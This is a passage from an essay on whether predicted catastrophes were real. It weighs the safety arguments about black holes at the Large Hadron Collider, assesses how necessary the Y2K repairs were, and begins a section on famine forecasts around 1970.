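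Otto Rössler, a University of Tübingen professor who had trained in immunology and become a pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that a black hole that didn't evaporate might grow fast enough to end the world slightly more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. Johnson reports that two journals rejected Rössler's work and that CERN's physicists never answered it formally. Instead, CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a gravitational physicist at a Max Planck institute in Germany, to comment. Nicolai judged the argument invalid and internally inconsistent, and CERN posted his comments on a website about its environmental record.

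Rössler had expected a cool reception because the warning came from "a group almost devoid of credentials in the field". CERN would have been just as reluctant to engage with him whether he was right or wrong, so its reluctance is weak evidence about the risk. A detailed calculation of how fast a black hole could grow would be much better evidence, and Giddings was already working on one with Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN.

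### Five steps to a safety case

In *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave several reasons the LHC was safe. After each one, they assumed it was wrong and looked for another.

A black hole made at the LHC should decay in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Giddings and Mangano conceded that Hawking's original derivation of black hole decay used assumptions that are apparently not valid, but later derivations that avoid them give the same result. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect decay, because anything that can decay will do so unless a conservation law prevents it. A black hole made from ordinary particles has no property that would prevent it from turning back into ordinary particles.

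If the LHC made stable black holes, most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. Matter slows charged objects in a well-understood way, whatever they are made of. The Earth would stop a black hole with one unit of charge and a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. If collisions at the LHC's energy can make such black holes, cosmic rays should have filled both the Earth and the Sun with them long ago. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3×10²² cosmic rays with at least that energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce a total of about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors. Since the Earth and the Sun are still here, charged black holes must be harmless.

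A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be both stable and neutral. In theory, a black hole can lose its charge because its electric field creates pairs of particles, and one of each pair cancels some of the charge. But this process relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so whatever prevented evaporation would probably prevent neutralization too. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but don't evaporate. They could not rule one out, so they went on to consider that case.

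A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity. One made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth at nearly the speed of light and hit about one particle on the way. The Earth's survival is therefore no evidence that neutral black holes are harmless. Most neutral black holes made at the LHC would also fly off into space, but a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

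**Growth inside the Earth.** A trapped black hole would start out far smaller than an atom and sweep a narrow tube through the rock. Its mass *M* would grow at the rate

d*M*/d*t* = π*r*²ρ*v*

where *r* is the distance from which it can capture matter, ρ is the density of the rock and *v* is its speed. At first it could capture a nucleus only by overcoming the electric forces that hold the nucleus in place. Once *r* was larger than an atom, it would pull in many atoms at once. Giddings and Mangano assumed that it absorbed everything it captured, and that the Earth's interior flowed into it freely, like a fluid. Both assumptions make growth faster than it would really be.

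The answer depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With eight or more, gravity is abnormally strong only at distances smaller than an atom. A black hole would soon outgrow that range and then pull in matter only through ordinary gravity, which is extremely weak for such a light object.

| Total dimensions | Shortest time for dangerous growth in the Earth | What would happen to dense stars |
|---|---|---|
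| 5 | About 300,000 years | White dwarfs would not survive beyond a few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarfs would be destroyed about as quickly |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | Massive white dwarfs would be gone within 80 million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | Neutron stars would be gone within about 10 million years of trapping one |

Even the shortest of these times is thousands of times longer than Rössler's five years. The Sun has about five billion years left, so the Earth is safe if there are seven or more dimensions, but the times for five and six dimensions are too short to be reassuring. In general, if the crossover scale is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom), a black hole would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies.

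For larger crossover scales, Giddings and Mangano needed an object that could stop a fast, neutral black hole, and they chose white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun packed into a ball the size of the Earth. A column through the middle of such a star, one square centimetre in cross-section, contains about 13×10¹⁵ grams of matter. Stopping the heaviest black hole the LHC could make would take at most 0.7×10¹⁵ grams in such a column with five dimensions, and 6.5×10¹⁵ grams with six.

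A suitable white dwarf must have a fairly weak magnetic field, because strong fields drain energy from cosmic rays before they reach the surface. It must also be old enough that any dangerous black holes would have had time to collect in it and destroy it. Giddings and Mangano calculated that such a star would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years, even if all cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which are the least effective at making them. Because the star is so dense, a black hole there would grow about 19,000 times as fast as in the Earth. If the crossover scale were above about 15 ångströms, the black hole would destroy the star within about five million years. Yet Giddings and Mangano listed eight known white dwarfs that are suitable and at least about 100 million years old, including four that are a billion years old or more.

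The two limits overlap, so there is no crossover scale at which the Earth would be in danger. Below 200 ångströms, black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, and above 15, the survival of white dwarfs shows that such black holes don't exist. The overlap also leaves room for error. When Giddings and Mangano assumed unrealistically slow growth inside a white dwarf, the lower limit rose only from 15 to 30 ångströms. Some mistakes in the theory of growth would cancel out. If black holes grew faster than expected, they could threaten the Earth at smaller crossover scales, but they would also destroy white dwarfs at those scales.

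Neutron stars provide a further check. They are dense enough to stop any of these black holes, but their magnetic fields are very strong, so Giddings and Mangano considered neutron stars with an ordinary star as a close companion. Cosmic rays hitting the companion would make neutral black holes, which would fly on into the neutron star unaffected by its field. This argument is weaker if the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, so the case for large crossover scales depends mainly on the white dwarfs.

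### Plaga's objections and CERN's assurances

In August 2008 Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist working as a German civil servant, posted a critique online. His expertise was much closer to the subject than Rössler's. He called the paper by Giddings and Mangano "excellent", but argued that it left "a residual catastrophic risk". Johnson describes Plaga's two arguments.

Plaga's first argument used a different model of small black holes, which the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had proposed in 2002. He concluded that a black hole might release as much energy every second as 12 megatons of TNT, and that white dwarfs might survive a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days that he had used a formula inconsistently and that his scenario was implausible. Plaga denied the inconsistency. Casadio and Harms later argued, with a colleague, that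 black holes at the LHC could not grow catastrophically in a model of this kind. Their disagreement counts strongly against Plaga's first argument, because they devised the model he used.

Plaga's second argument was that nobody can reliably predict how the lightest black holes would behave, and that they might pass through white dwarfs without stopping. Giddings and Mangano had excluded these by assuming that a black hole must have at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong. Johnson found no response from CERN to this argument. It has some merit, because in Giddings and Mangano's own formula, the amount of matter needed to stop a black hole of a given mass rises steeply with the mass at which gravity becomes strong. But neutron stars, which are millions of times denser than white dwarfs, should still stop such black holes, and the argument also requires the black holes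 to be stable and neutral.

Plaga asked CERN to raise the LHC's energy in small steps, not to abandon the machine. CERN ended up doing something like this by accident. In September 2008, before any collisions, an electrical fault tore magnets from the tunnel floor. Repairs took more than a year, and CERN then decided to start at half the planned energy.

CERN's assurances became stronger as they passed up the organization, although the evidence stayed the same. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues, a group of five that included Mangano and three others from CERN's theory division, relied on that work and wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called their report "proof". Johnson is right to criticize this, but he goes too far in saying that Giddings and Mangano never relied on the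 survival of the Sun, because they did for charged black holes.

The physicists also avoided giving probabilities. According to Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, CERN's chief scientific officer told the New Yorker that staff were told to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. The caution was understandable, because the Brookhaven dispute had shown how easily people mistake an upper limit for an estimate. But no physicist had shown that the probability was zero. Mangano did give a number at a conference in Oxford. He said that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, the chance that even one suitable white dwarf would have survived was less than 10⁻⁴⁰.

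### Why no court decided the question

Wagner and Sancho could not easily sue CERN in Hawaii, so they sued the United States Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the LHC. They argued that federal law required an environmental impact statement. Even a victory would only have required a pause while officials wrote the statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in 2008 because the American contribution was too small to give the court jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that it belonged in politics.

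Lawsuits in Europe also failed. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has immunity under a treaty. In Germany, plaintiffs tried to make the government use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation. They lost, and appealed to the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. By November 2009, Johnson had found no court that had ruled on whether the LHC was safe. The courts would have dismissed the lawsuits on the same grounds if the danger had been real, so the dismissals are not evidence against the alarm.

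American law has a similar gap for the government's own experiments. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* points out that the statute that lets people sue federal agencies for negligence provides only compensation after the harm, which would be of little use if an experiment destroyed the world.

A judge who did reach the merits would have trouble finding a neutral expert. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and many of the others know them. Johnson proposes that judges examine what they can assess, such as the experts' career interests, the culture of their organization and the complexity of their argument, since more steps leave more room for biased choices. He thinks all three were reasons to be sceptical of CERN, though he does not say that the LHC was dangerous.

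His point about complexity applies only to arguments in which every step has to be right. Each added step weakens such an argument, but adding a backup that would be enough on its own strengthens the case. Giddings and Mangano's paper contains both kinds of addition. Its calculation about white dwarfs has many steps that must all be right, but it matters only if the arguments about decay and charge have already failed.

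### When the safety argument might be wrong

Mangano's figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ assumes that his calculation is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this point in *Probing the Improbable*. When experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they are giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. But they may have used a false theory, applied a good theory through a bad model, or made a mistake in the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

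P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the experts' estimate multiplied by the chance that their argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk of catastrophe in that case. If the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave one chance in a thousand of catastrophe, the second term is one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. When the experts' estimate is as small as 10⁻⁴⁰, almost all of the probability comes from the second term.

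Ord and colleagues gave several reasons to take such failures seriously. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Physics may be more reliable, but physicists have made serious mistakes even when lives were at stake. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues also counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' strangelet argument for Brookhaven. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

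They then applied the formula to the LHC. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people. Suppose that society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. The second term must then satisfy:

P(X|not A) P(not A) ≤ 1,000 ÷ (6.5×10⁹) ≈ 1.5×10⁻⁷

Suppose also that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's has a serious flaw, so P(not A) is 10⁻⁴. Then P(X|not A) must be below 1.5×10⁻³, or 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a good argument. They concluded that CERN's report should not settle the question of safety, and called for further work by a group that included people from outside physics.

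A good argument for a lower figure is that a mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger. If Giddings and Mangano had made an error about white dwarfs, the Earth would still be safe unless gravity were strong at the LHC's energies and black holes were both stable and neutral. Someone generous to the critics might give strong gravity one chance in ten and stable black holes one chance in a thousand. Together these put the probability at 0.01%, well below the limit, even before counting the need for neutrality. The argument's weakness is that it assumes the conditions are independent, when an unknown flaw in physicists' understanding of gravity might make several of them true together.

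Backup arguments also reduce the chance that the whole case fails. Ord and colleagues recognized this, and praised Giddings and Mangano for offering three arguments in sequence: that black holes decay, that stable ones would keep their charge, and that dense stars rule out the rest. If each had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. They aren't fully independent, since the same two physicists set them out and all three rely on current physics. But the link between the first two makes a disaster less likely. If black holes don't evaporate, they probably don't lose their charge either, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun is evidence that charged ones are harmless. So 10⁻⁴ seems too high for the chance that the entire case fails, although nobody has shown how much lower it should be.

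An obvious objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and any proof might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. The LHC was different because physicists had published theories under which it would make black holes. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed ignored this difference when he told the New York Times that there was a tiny chance of the LHC making "dragons that might eat us up". Johnson calls this a straw man, since the critics had a specific mechanism in mind. Ord and colleagues leave open the hard question of how much theoretical support a mechanism needs before it deserves this kind of analysis.

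Ord and colleagues also applied their reasoning to their own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was wrong and that readers should trust a report's figure of one in a billion, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about one in ten million. Their formula is correct and shows that no one should take 10⁻⁴⁰ at face value as the risk from the LHC, but it doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous. Quantum theory and the survival of old stars provided strong enough evidence against the mechanism to make this alarm unfounded.

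### Looking for black holes in the collisions

In August 2008 John Ellis, the first-named author of CERN's safety review, told colleagues that the best answer to the critics was to get the LHC working, because within a few weeks everyone would know that the review had been right. Johnson objects that a working collider would not prove this, and on this point he is correct. By Giddings and Mangano's figures, a trapped black hole would need at least tens of thousands of years to become dangerous. The world would look the same after a few weeks or decades of collisions whether or not a black hole was growing inside it, so survival is almost no evidence either way. A faster disaster would have left nobody to record it, a problem Tegmark and Bostrom raised about Brookhaven.

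A search for black holes in the collisions themselves is much better evidence. A black hole that evaporated as expected would burst into many energetic particles. Physicists at the LHC's two main detectors, ATLAS and CMS, have looked for such bursts and found none. The bursts would have been harmless, so the physicists could have survived to report them. If the LHC were making a black hole every second, as Giddings had once thought possible, the detectors should have recorded a great many. The result therefore counts against the theories that made the fear plausible, and it does not depend on cosmic rays or white dwarfs.

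The absence of bursts is weaker evidence against black holes that never evaporate. A stable, neutral one would pass through the detector without a burst, and physicists could infer its presence only if the particles they detected had unbalanced momentum. But both kinds of black hole require gravity to be strong at the LHC's energies. Unless Hawking was wrong about evaporation, the absence of bursts means the collisions are not making black holes of either kind, at least at the masses and rates the searches could detect.

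## The Y2K bug: averted, overblown, or both

Physicists ran both colliders despite the alarms, so no precaution can explain why the Earth survived. The Y2K bug is harder to judge, because governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers before 2000 began. Less than 12 hours after the new year reached the American mainland, officials were facing questions about whether the predictions had been overblown, according to UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000). John Koskinen, who chaired the president's council on the problem, answered that without repairs, systems in telecommunications and finance "would simply have not functioned".

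A quiet New Year couldn't show whether Koskinen was right, because companies had already repaired the systems he meant. This problem is called the preparedness paradox. The best ways around it are to look at the faults people found before 2000 and at what happened to countries and firms that had done little to prepare.

### How a two-digit year goes wrong

In the early 1960s, a byte of computer memory, enough for one digit of a date, cost about a dollar, so programmers left out the century and stored 1968 as 68. They expected their programs to be long gone by 2000. But the practice continued after memory became cheaper because new programs had to exchange data with old ones, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999).

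The trouble came when a program compared dates on either side of 2000. Suppose that it has to work out the length of a loan that runs from July 1998 to July 2005:

With four digits: 2005 − 1998 = 7 years

With two digits: 05 − 98 = −93 years

Some programs would ignore the minus sign and charge interest for 93 years, and others would stop. A shop's card reader would treat a card that expired in "00" as almost a century out of date. The clocks in many personal computers had a separate fault and would go back to 1980, although setting the date once would fix most of them.

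Programmers could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but expensive. They could also use "windowing", which kept two digits and added a rule for reading them, such as treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper, but connected programs had to use the same rule, and the fault would return once dates passed the end of the window. Either way, programmers had to find every date in millions of lines of code.

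Nobody seriously disputed that the fault existed. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because her birth year was recorded as "88".

### Three claims from different people

Software professionals made the first claim, that business programs would fail. Lecturers at Cambridge had told computer science students about the problem since the mid-1970s. In *The Millennium Bug*, Ross Anderson (1999) recalls working in 1986 for a bank that was about to install new accounting software. His boss warned that it would begin to fail in 1999, first on 180-day deposits and then on shorter ones. The bank refused to change its plans, his boss resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s, and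 reportedly told Congress that he was "one of the culprits".

The second claim concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pipelines, medical equipment and power stations. Engineers, consultants and government campaigns all spread it. A British campaign brochure in 1998 said the world had about seven billion embedded systems. It reported that around 5% had failed tests, and 50 to 80% of the more sophisticated ones. These figures were alarming because nobody could repair a chip by rewriting a program. Someone would have to find and replace it, or scrap the machine.

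The third claim was that failures in power, telephones, banks and transport would bring one another down and end normal life. Survivalist writers and religious groups spread this version and called it "The End Of The World As We Know It". Weaker versions had some expert support. In July 1998 Anderson, by then a computer scientist at Cambridge, estimated about a 5% chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours or a failure of the banking system. He bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly because he feared unrest. The Senate Special Committee wrote in February 1999 that it had no data to suggest a nationwide social or economic collapse.

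Some of the leading sceptics were outsiders. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) describes a small group known as "Pollyannas", who thought most of the repair work was a waste. The group included an investigative journalist and Quiggin himself, who is an economist, but it also had support from a computer analyst running a major Y2K programme in Melbourne. Siding with specialists against outsiders would therefore have meant supporting the alarm. It would have been a poor guide to how much to spend, because many of the specialists were also selling repairs. The consultancy Gartner, for example, both promoted concern about Y2K and sold advice on it.

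### What the repairs cost

Quiggin cites estimates of A$12 billion for Australia and up to US$500 billion for the world, neither of which is reliable. He suspects that the Australian figure is too high, because the federal government spent about A$0.5 billion on its own systems and did the work more systematically than most of the economy. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, attributes the world figure to a Newsweek journalist and also cites a market research firm's estimate of $320 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under the United Nations with money from the World Bank, put private spending worldwide at $200 billion. The American share was probably at least $100 billion.

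Some of this money bought things companies would have needed anyway. They replaced old equipment a few years early, and many made their first complete list of the systems they owned.

Quiggin attributes the rest of the spending to how organizations assign blame. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if nothing went wrong and might be sued if something did. Having everything checked avoided that risk, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Some people were opportunistic, such as the Cambridge department that asked for a new microwave oven for its staff room, but honest people could overspend under these conditions too. The argument explains why overspending was likely, but estimating the amount requires other evidence.

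### What people could have known by December 1999

Anderson published such evidence three weeks before the date. He sat on the Y2K committee of Cambridge University, which asked its departments and institutes to list their systems and find out which would fail. The university had about 7,000 staff, ran laboratories with dangerous equipment and treated patients, and its colleges worked much like hotels. He therefore thought it a good sample of small and medium-sized businesses. Most systems were fine, and the faulty ones fell into five groups:

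- Machines that needed only a manual change of date in January. Most of these were personal computers.
- Equipment on which a wrong date didn't matter, such as a heart monitor that stamped its tapes with the date. Doctors interpreted the tapes at once and filed only their report.
- Instruments that researchers had built for themselves, whose failure would inconvenience nobody else.
- Equipment that would have failed without a software patch, but for which the manufacturer had supplied one. This group included all the major equipment affected, such as magnetic resonance scanners.
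- Equipment that the university had to replace, including some radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms.

Anderson concluded that none of these faults would have seriously harmed the university, even if everyone had ignored them until January. If an electronic door failed, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. He thought the average small-business owner, who was doing nothing about the bug, was probably behaving rationally.

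This is good evidence about the equipment that the university replaced, but weaker evidence that repairs were unnecessary in general. The university needed to do little partly because of its suppliers' work, and the scanners would have failed if their manufacturers had also done nothing.

Anderson had another reason to doubt that computer failures would destroy companies. Firms that sold backup services had long claimed that the average business could not survive more than a short time without its computers. In the early 1990s a terrorist bomb at Bishopsgate in the City of London wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms, and some banks lost access to their data for days, but no firm was reported to have closed. Anderson still thought that a large company, possibly a bank, might collapse, and expected some disruption to utilities abroad. Journalists had given his warnings in 1997 and 1998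 massive coverage but found his reassurance boring.

In 1998 he gave a 60% chance to disruption in Britain caused by business failures overseas, and only 20% to no measurable damage. The quiet outcome counts against the 60% figure, but it is very weak evidence against his 5% for a national emergency, since an event with that probability usually doesn't happen.

The period before January 2000 provided another test, because many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and programs that look ahead had met dates in 2000 even earlier. Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of that year. Quiggin pointed out that no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999. On Gartner's proportions, there would be about twice as many failures from January 2000 as in 1999, so with none in 1999, the best estimate was none afterwards,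 even without further repairs.

The best estimate is indeed zero, but the evidence leaves room for more. Let λ be the number of critical failures to expect in 1999. If failures are rare and independent of one another, the Poisson model applies, and the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−λ). That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3, so 3 is the 95% upper limit for 1999. Gartner's figures put 65% of failures from 1 January 2000 onwards, which makes the upper limit for that period:

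3 × 65 ÷ 35 ≈ 5.6

A year without critical failures was therefore compatible with five or six later. Arguably, though, 1999 did have one. In the last days of December, card readers that the bank HSBC supplied to British shops began rejecting valid cards, because the readers checked dates four working days ahead. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. If this counts as one critical failure, the best estimate for the following period rises to about two and the upper limit to about nine.

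Even nine such failures would not come close to ending normal life, but the calculation has weaknesses. The year was quiet partly because companies had already made many repairs. Accounting programs process future dates, so their faults could appear early, but a machine with a faulty clock could run normally until midnight on 31 December, and Gartner expected failures of embedded systems to peak around then. The Poisson model also assumes that one failure does not cause another, so it can't rule out a cascade. By late 1999, Quiggin's inference was a good reason to stop checking ordinary business software, but not power stations.

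### Countries and firms that did little

Pinker, who likens fear of AI to the Y2K bug, bases his argument on the countries and small businesses that made no preparations. Italy is the usual example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. In November a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Italy then had the same sort of trouble as everywhere else. Court computers failed in Naples and Venice, the system at a court in Bari erased its data for 1999, and about 20 small towns reported problems.

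But Italy did prepare, although it seems to have done so late and less thoroughly than the United States. It spent about $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 for each telephone line, about half the American figure of $195. The gap in total spending was probably wider, because American organizations had done much of their work in earlier years.

Parts of eastern Europe come closer to an untreated group. The International Y2K Cooperation Center adjusted each country's spending for the number of automated systems it had, and the results ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Senate Special Committee listed only one problem in Bulgaria, where some internet servers were unavailable shortly after midnight. Anderson had noticed that British companies were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while similar companies with similar equipment in South Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing.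 In the Czech Republic, taxi meters and a land registry malfunctioned. In South Korea, about 900 families lost their heating, and a court summoned 170 people to appear in January 1900.

Officials suggested that such countries had less to lose because they used fewer computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older machines should have suffered most, since old programs were the most likely to use two-digit years.

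In a survey, more than 40% of America's 14 million small businesses had said they planned to do nothing about the bug, but few of them reported failures. The president's council replied that firms rarely report problems they fix quickly, and that more than 70% of companies had experienced a Y2K fault before 2000, almost always without the public noticing. Quiggin observes that this amounts to saying that "fix on failure", or repairing a fault when it appears instead of searching for it beforehand, worked. People deal with most software bugs this way.

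Schools are a weaker test. Quiggin's *Y2K*, an essay for the 25th anniversary, lists them among the organizations that had done little to prepare and had no serious trouble. But a school can manage for a week with the wrong dates on its records, so its experience is little evidence of how an unprepared bank would have fared.

### Did the unprepared benefit from other people's repairs?

Defenders of the repair effort say that work done elsewhere protected late starters. Good evidence supports part of this claim. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code on large business computers, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Automated tools instead cut it to a few cents. Engineers who started early also found out which kinds of equipment were safe, so others did not need to test them again. The International Y2K Cooperation Center calls this "leapfrogging". The Senate Special Committee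 adds that multinational companies repaired their plants abroad, and that a good deal of work took place in the last two months of 1999. Some organizations set their clocks back or worked by hand over New Year.

Quiggin objects that this defence contradicts the original alarm. If people had to check vast numbers of devices individually, then checks in America could not have protected a device in Italy. He is right about individual checks, but his objection doesn't apply to software that thousands of customers buy from one supplier, since a single patch can serve them all. Tools from abroad made it cheaper to repair programs that a bank or ministry had written for itself, but somebody still had to repair them, so work done abroad can't explain why these programs kept working in places that did nothing.

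Some American shops had not installed free updates to their card-payment software, and in January it charged customers more than once for the same purchase. These shops are a small natural test of what happened without the repair. The fault was real and caused trouble, but the shops could fix it within days.

Quiggin also asks why Australia didn't wait and benefit in the same way. Not every country could have waited, because somebody had to write the tools and work out which equipment was safe. But Australia could have repaired its critical systems early and left the rest until repairs were cheap. The late starters' success therefore helps to justify the pioneers' work, but it undermines the advice that everyone else had to hurry.

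### Faults found and faults missed

The best evidence that some repairs were necessary comes from tests. Thomas led the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years, so he had an interest in showing that the repairs were needed, but he gives specific cases. Britain's Ministry of Defence admitted that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired back at an attacker. When Chrysler set the clocks in one of its car plants to 31 December 1999, the security system stopped anyone from getting in or out. About 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not accept cards expiring after 1999, so Visa asked banks to stop issuing such cards until shops had better machines.

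Tests also showed that dangerous chips were rare. The food company Kraft examined 832 industrial controllers and found that only 10% used dates. About 4% of those had a date problem, or 0.4% of the total. In late 1998 and early 1999, American experts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 they had cut the estimate to 0.001%. When a chip did fail, the machine often kept running and just gave its operators the wrong date or faulty records.

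Quiggin argues that this was predictable, because any device that stopped when it had the wrong date would also have stopped whenever someone changed its battery. This is a good reason to expect few dangerous chips, but some existed. At the end of 1996, a leap year, controllers at an aluminium plant failed because their program couldn't handle a 366th day. The whole system shut down, damaging equipment.

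Thomas also lists failures that occurred despite the repairs. The most alarming is the shutdown of 15 nuclear reactors in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, for which he cites a news page that no longer exists. American records don't support this claim. Three American reactors shut down on 30 and 31 December, before the date changed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *All Nuclear Facilities in Eastern United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000) attributes the shutdowns to equipment problems that officials did not believe were related to Y2K. Computerworld's *U.S. Officials Cautious, Upbeat on Y2K Prospects* reported that one of the three shutdowns, at Catawba, followed a computer problem that was still under investigation.

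At least seven American plants had Y2K faults. EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* reported that all were in support systems and that restarting the computer fixed most of them. Two Spanish plants had trouble with non-critical computers. The most serious report came from Ukraine, where a system failure cut a nuclear plant's output by 45%, but the Senate Special Committee could not confirm that Y2K was the cause. The figure of 15 may be a count of reactors with any fault at all.

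Thomas attributes one of the confirmed failures to a faulty Y2K fix. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that American ground computers could not process data from an intelligence satellite for about three hours from midnight Greenwich time. Trying to find and fix every fault had risks as well as costs, because each change to a program could introduce a new fault.

The Y2K failure that harmed people most attracted no attention in January 2000. A computer at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield calculated pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, partly from their age. From 4 January it got their ages wrong, and over more than four months about 150 high-risk women were told their risk was low. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reported that four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions.

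Chozos, in *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, describes how the fault lasted so long. In January a maternity sister noticed that too few women were getting high-risk results, and phoned the laboratory several times. The person who had tested the system for Y2K dismissed the reports. A midwife at another hospital began raising the same concern in March and eventually wrote a formal letter. In May two nurses asked the laboratory to correct two women's dates of birth, and staff saw that the calculated risk did not change. The man who maintained the software then found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes.

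Fix on failure works when people can see the failure, as with a jammed ticket machine, but a wrong medical result looks just like a right one. Someone had carried out a Y2K test at the hospital, but it made staff less willing to believe the warnings.

Fix on failure also requires enough people to do the repairs. An engineer who had worked on software for pathology laboratories wrote in reply to Quiggin's anniversary essay that if all the blood-testing machines had failed at once, urgent samples would have piled up and started to go bad. Quiggin agrees that critical systems needed repair beforehand, but he objects that people applied the same standard to offices with nothing critical in them. He sat on the board of one such office, where the recommended checks included the microwave oven.

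### A verdict on each claim

Repairs averted the harm predicted for business software, at least in large organizations that depended on dates. Programmers found the faults in tests and fixed them in time, and the shops that skipped their updates show what happened otherwise. How much harm the repairs averted is unknown. The Senate Special Committee judged the spending necessary and subtitled its final report "Crisis Averted", and the director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center also said the work had averted a crisis. Both bodies had campaigned for the repairs, and neither weighed the costs against the benefits. The averted harm was probably late payments, wrong bills, lost trade and some hidden errors like the one in Sheffield. For most small firms, which could fix faults as they appeared, the warnings were overblown.

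The claim about embedded chips was overblown. Dangerous faults existed, and it made sense to look for them in missiles, power stations and hospitals. But early estimates of how many chips would fail were thousands of times too high, and most of the failures would have been harmless. The Senate Special Committee defended the spending by citing what experts had told it in 1998 and early 1999. That is a fair defence of starting the search, but a much weaker one of continuing to check everything after the tests had come back clean.

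The claim that normal life would end was unfounded. It depended on huge numbers of chips failing at the same moment, and tests had shown that they would not. Eastern European countries that had repaired very little had no cascading failures. The Senate Special Committee's list includes cascading power-line failures in Pakistan, but the committee could not confirm that Y2K caused them. A milder claim is that failures at several unrepaired American or British banks would have spread through the financial system for days or weeks. This remains unresolved because no country that depended so heavily on computers left its banks unrepaired.

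## The mass famines forecast around 1970

Like the Y2K bug, hunger in the 1960s was a real problem that people were already working on when others predicted a catastrophe. Famines did not occur on the scale predicted. It is easier to tell whether the best-known warnings prevented mass famine than whether warnings prevented a Y2K disaster, because the main remedy for hunger was already spreading when those warnings appeared.

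### Two books and their dates

In their 1967 book *Famine 1975!*, the brothers William and Paul Paddock predicted that several poor countries would be in a food crisis by 1975. The statistician Bruce Trumbo summarized their argument in a 1969 review, *A Matter of Fertility*. Populations in poor countries were growing fast while farming stagnated, and these countries could not pay for all the food they would need to import. Wheat was the only grain that mattered for relief. Four countries exported it in quantity, and only the United States had a history of giving it away. Since even American farms could not feed everyone, the United States would have to choose whom to save.

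The Paddocks proposed allocating food aid by triage, the method army doctors use when they have too many casualties to treat. They divided countries into those that would survive without help, those that would survive only with it, and those that could not be saved. They put Pakistan in the second group, which should receive food, and India in the third.

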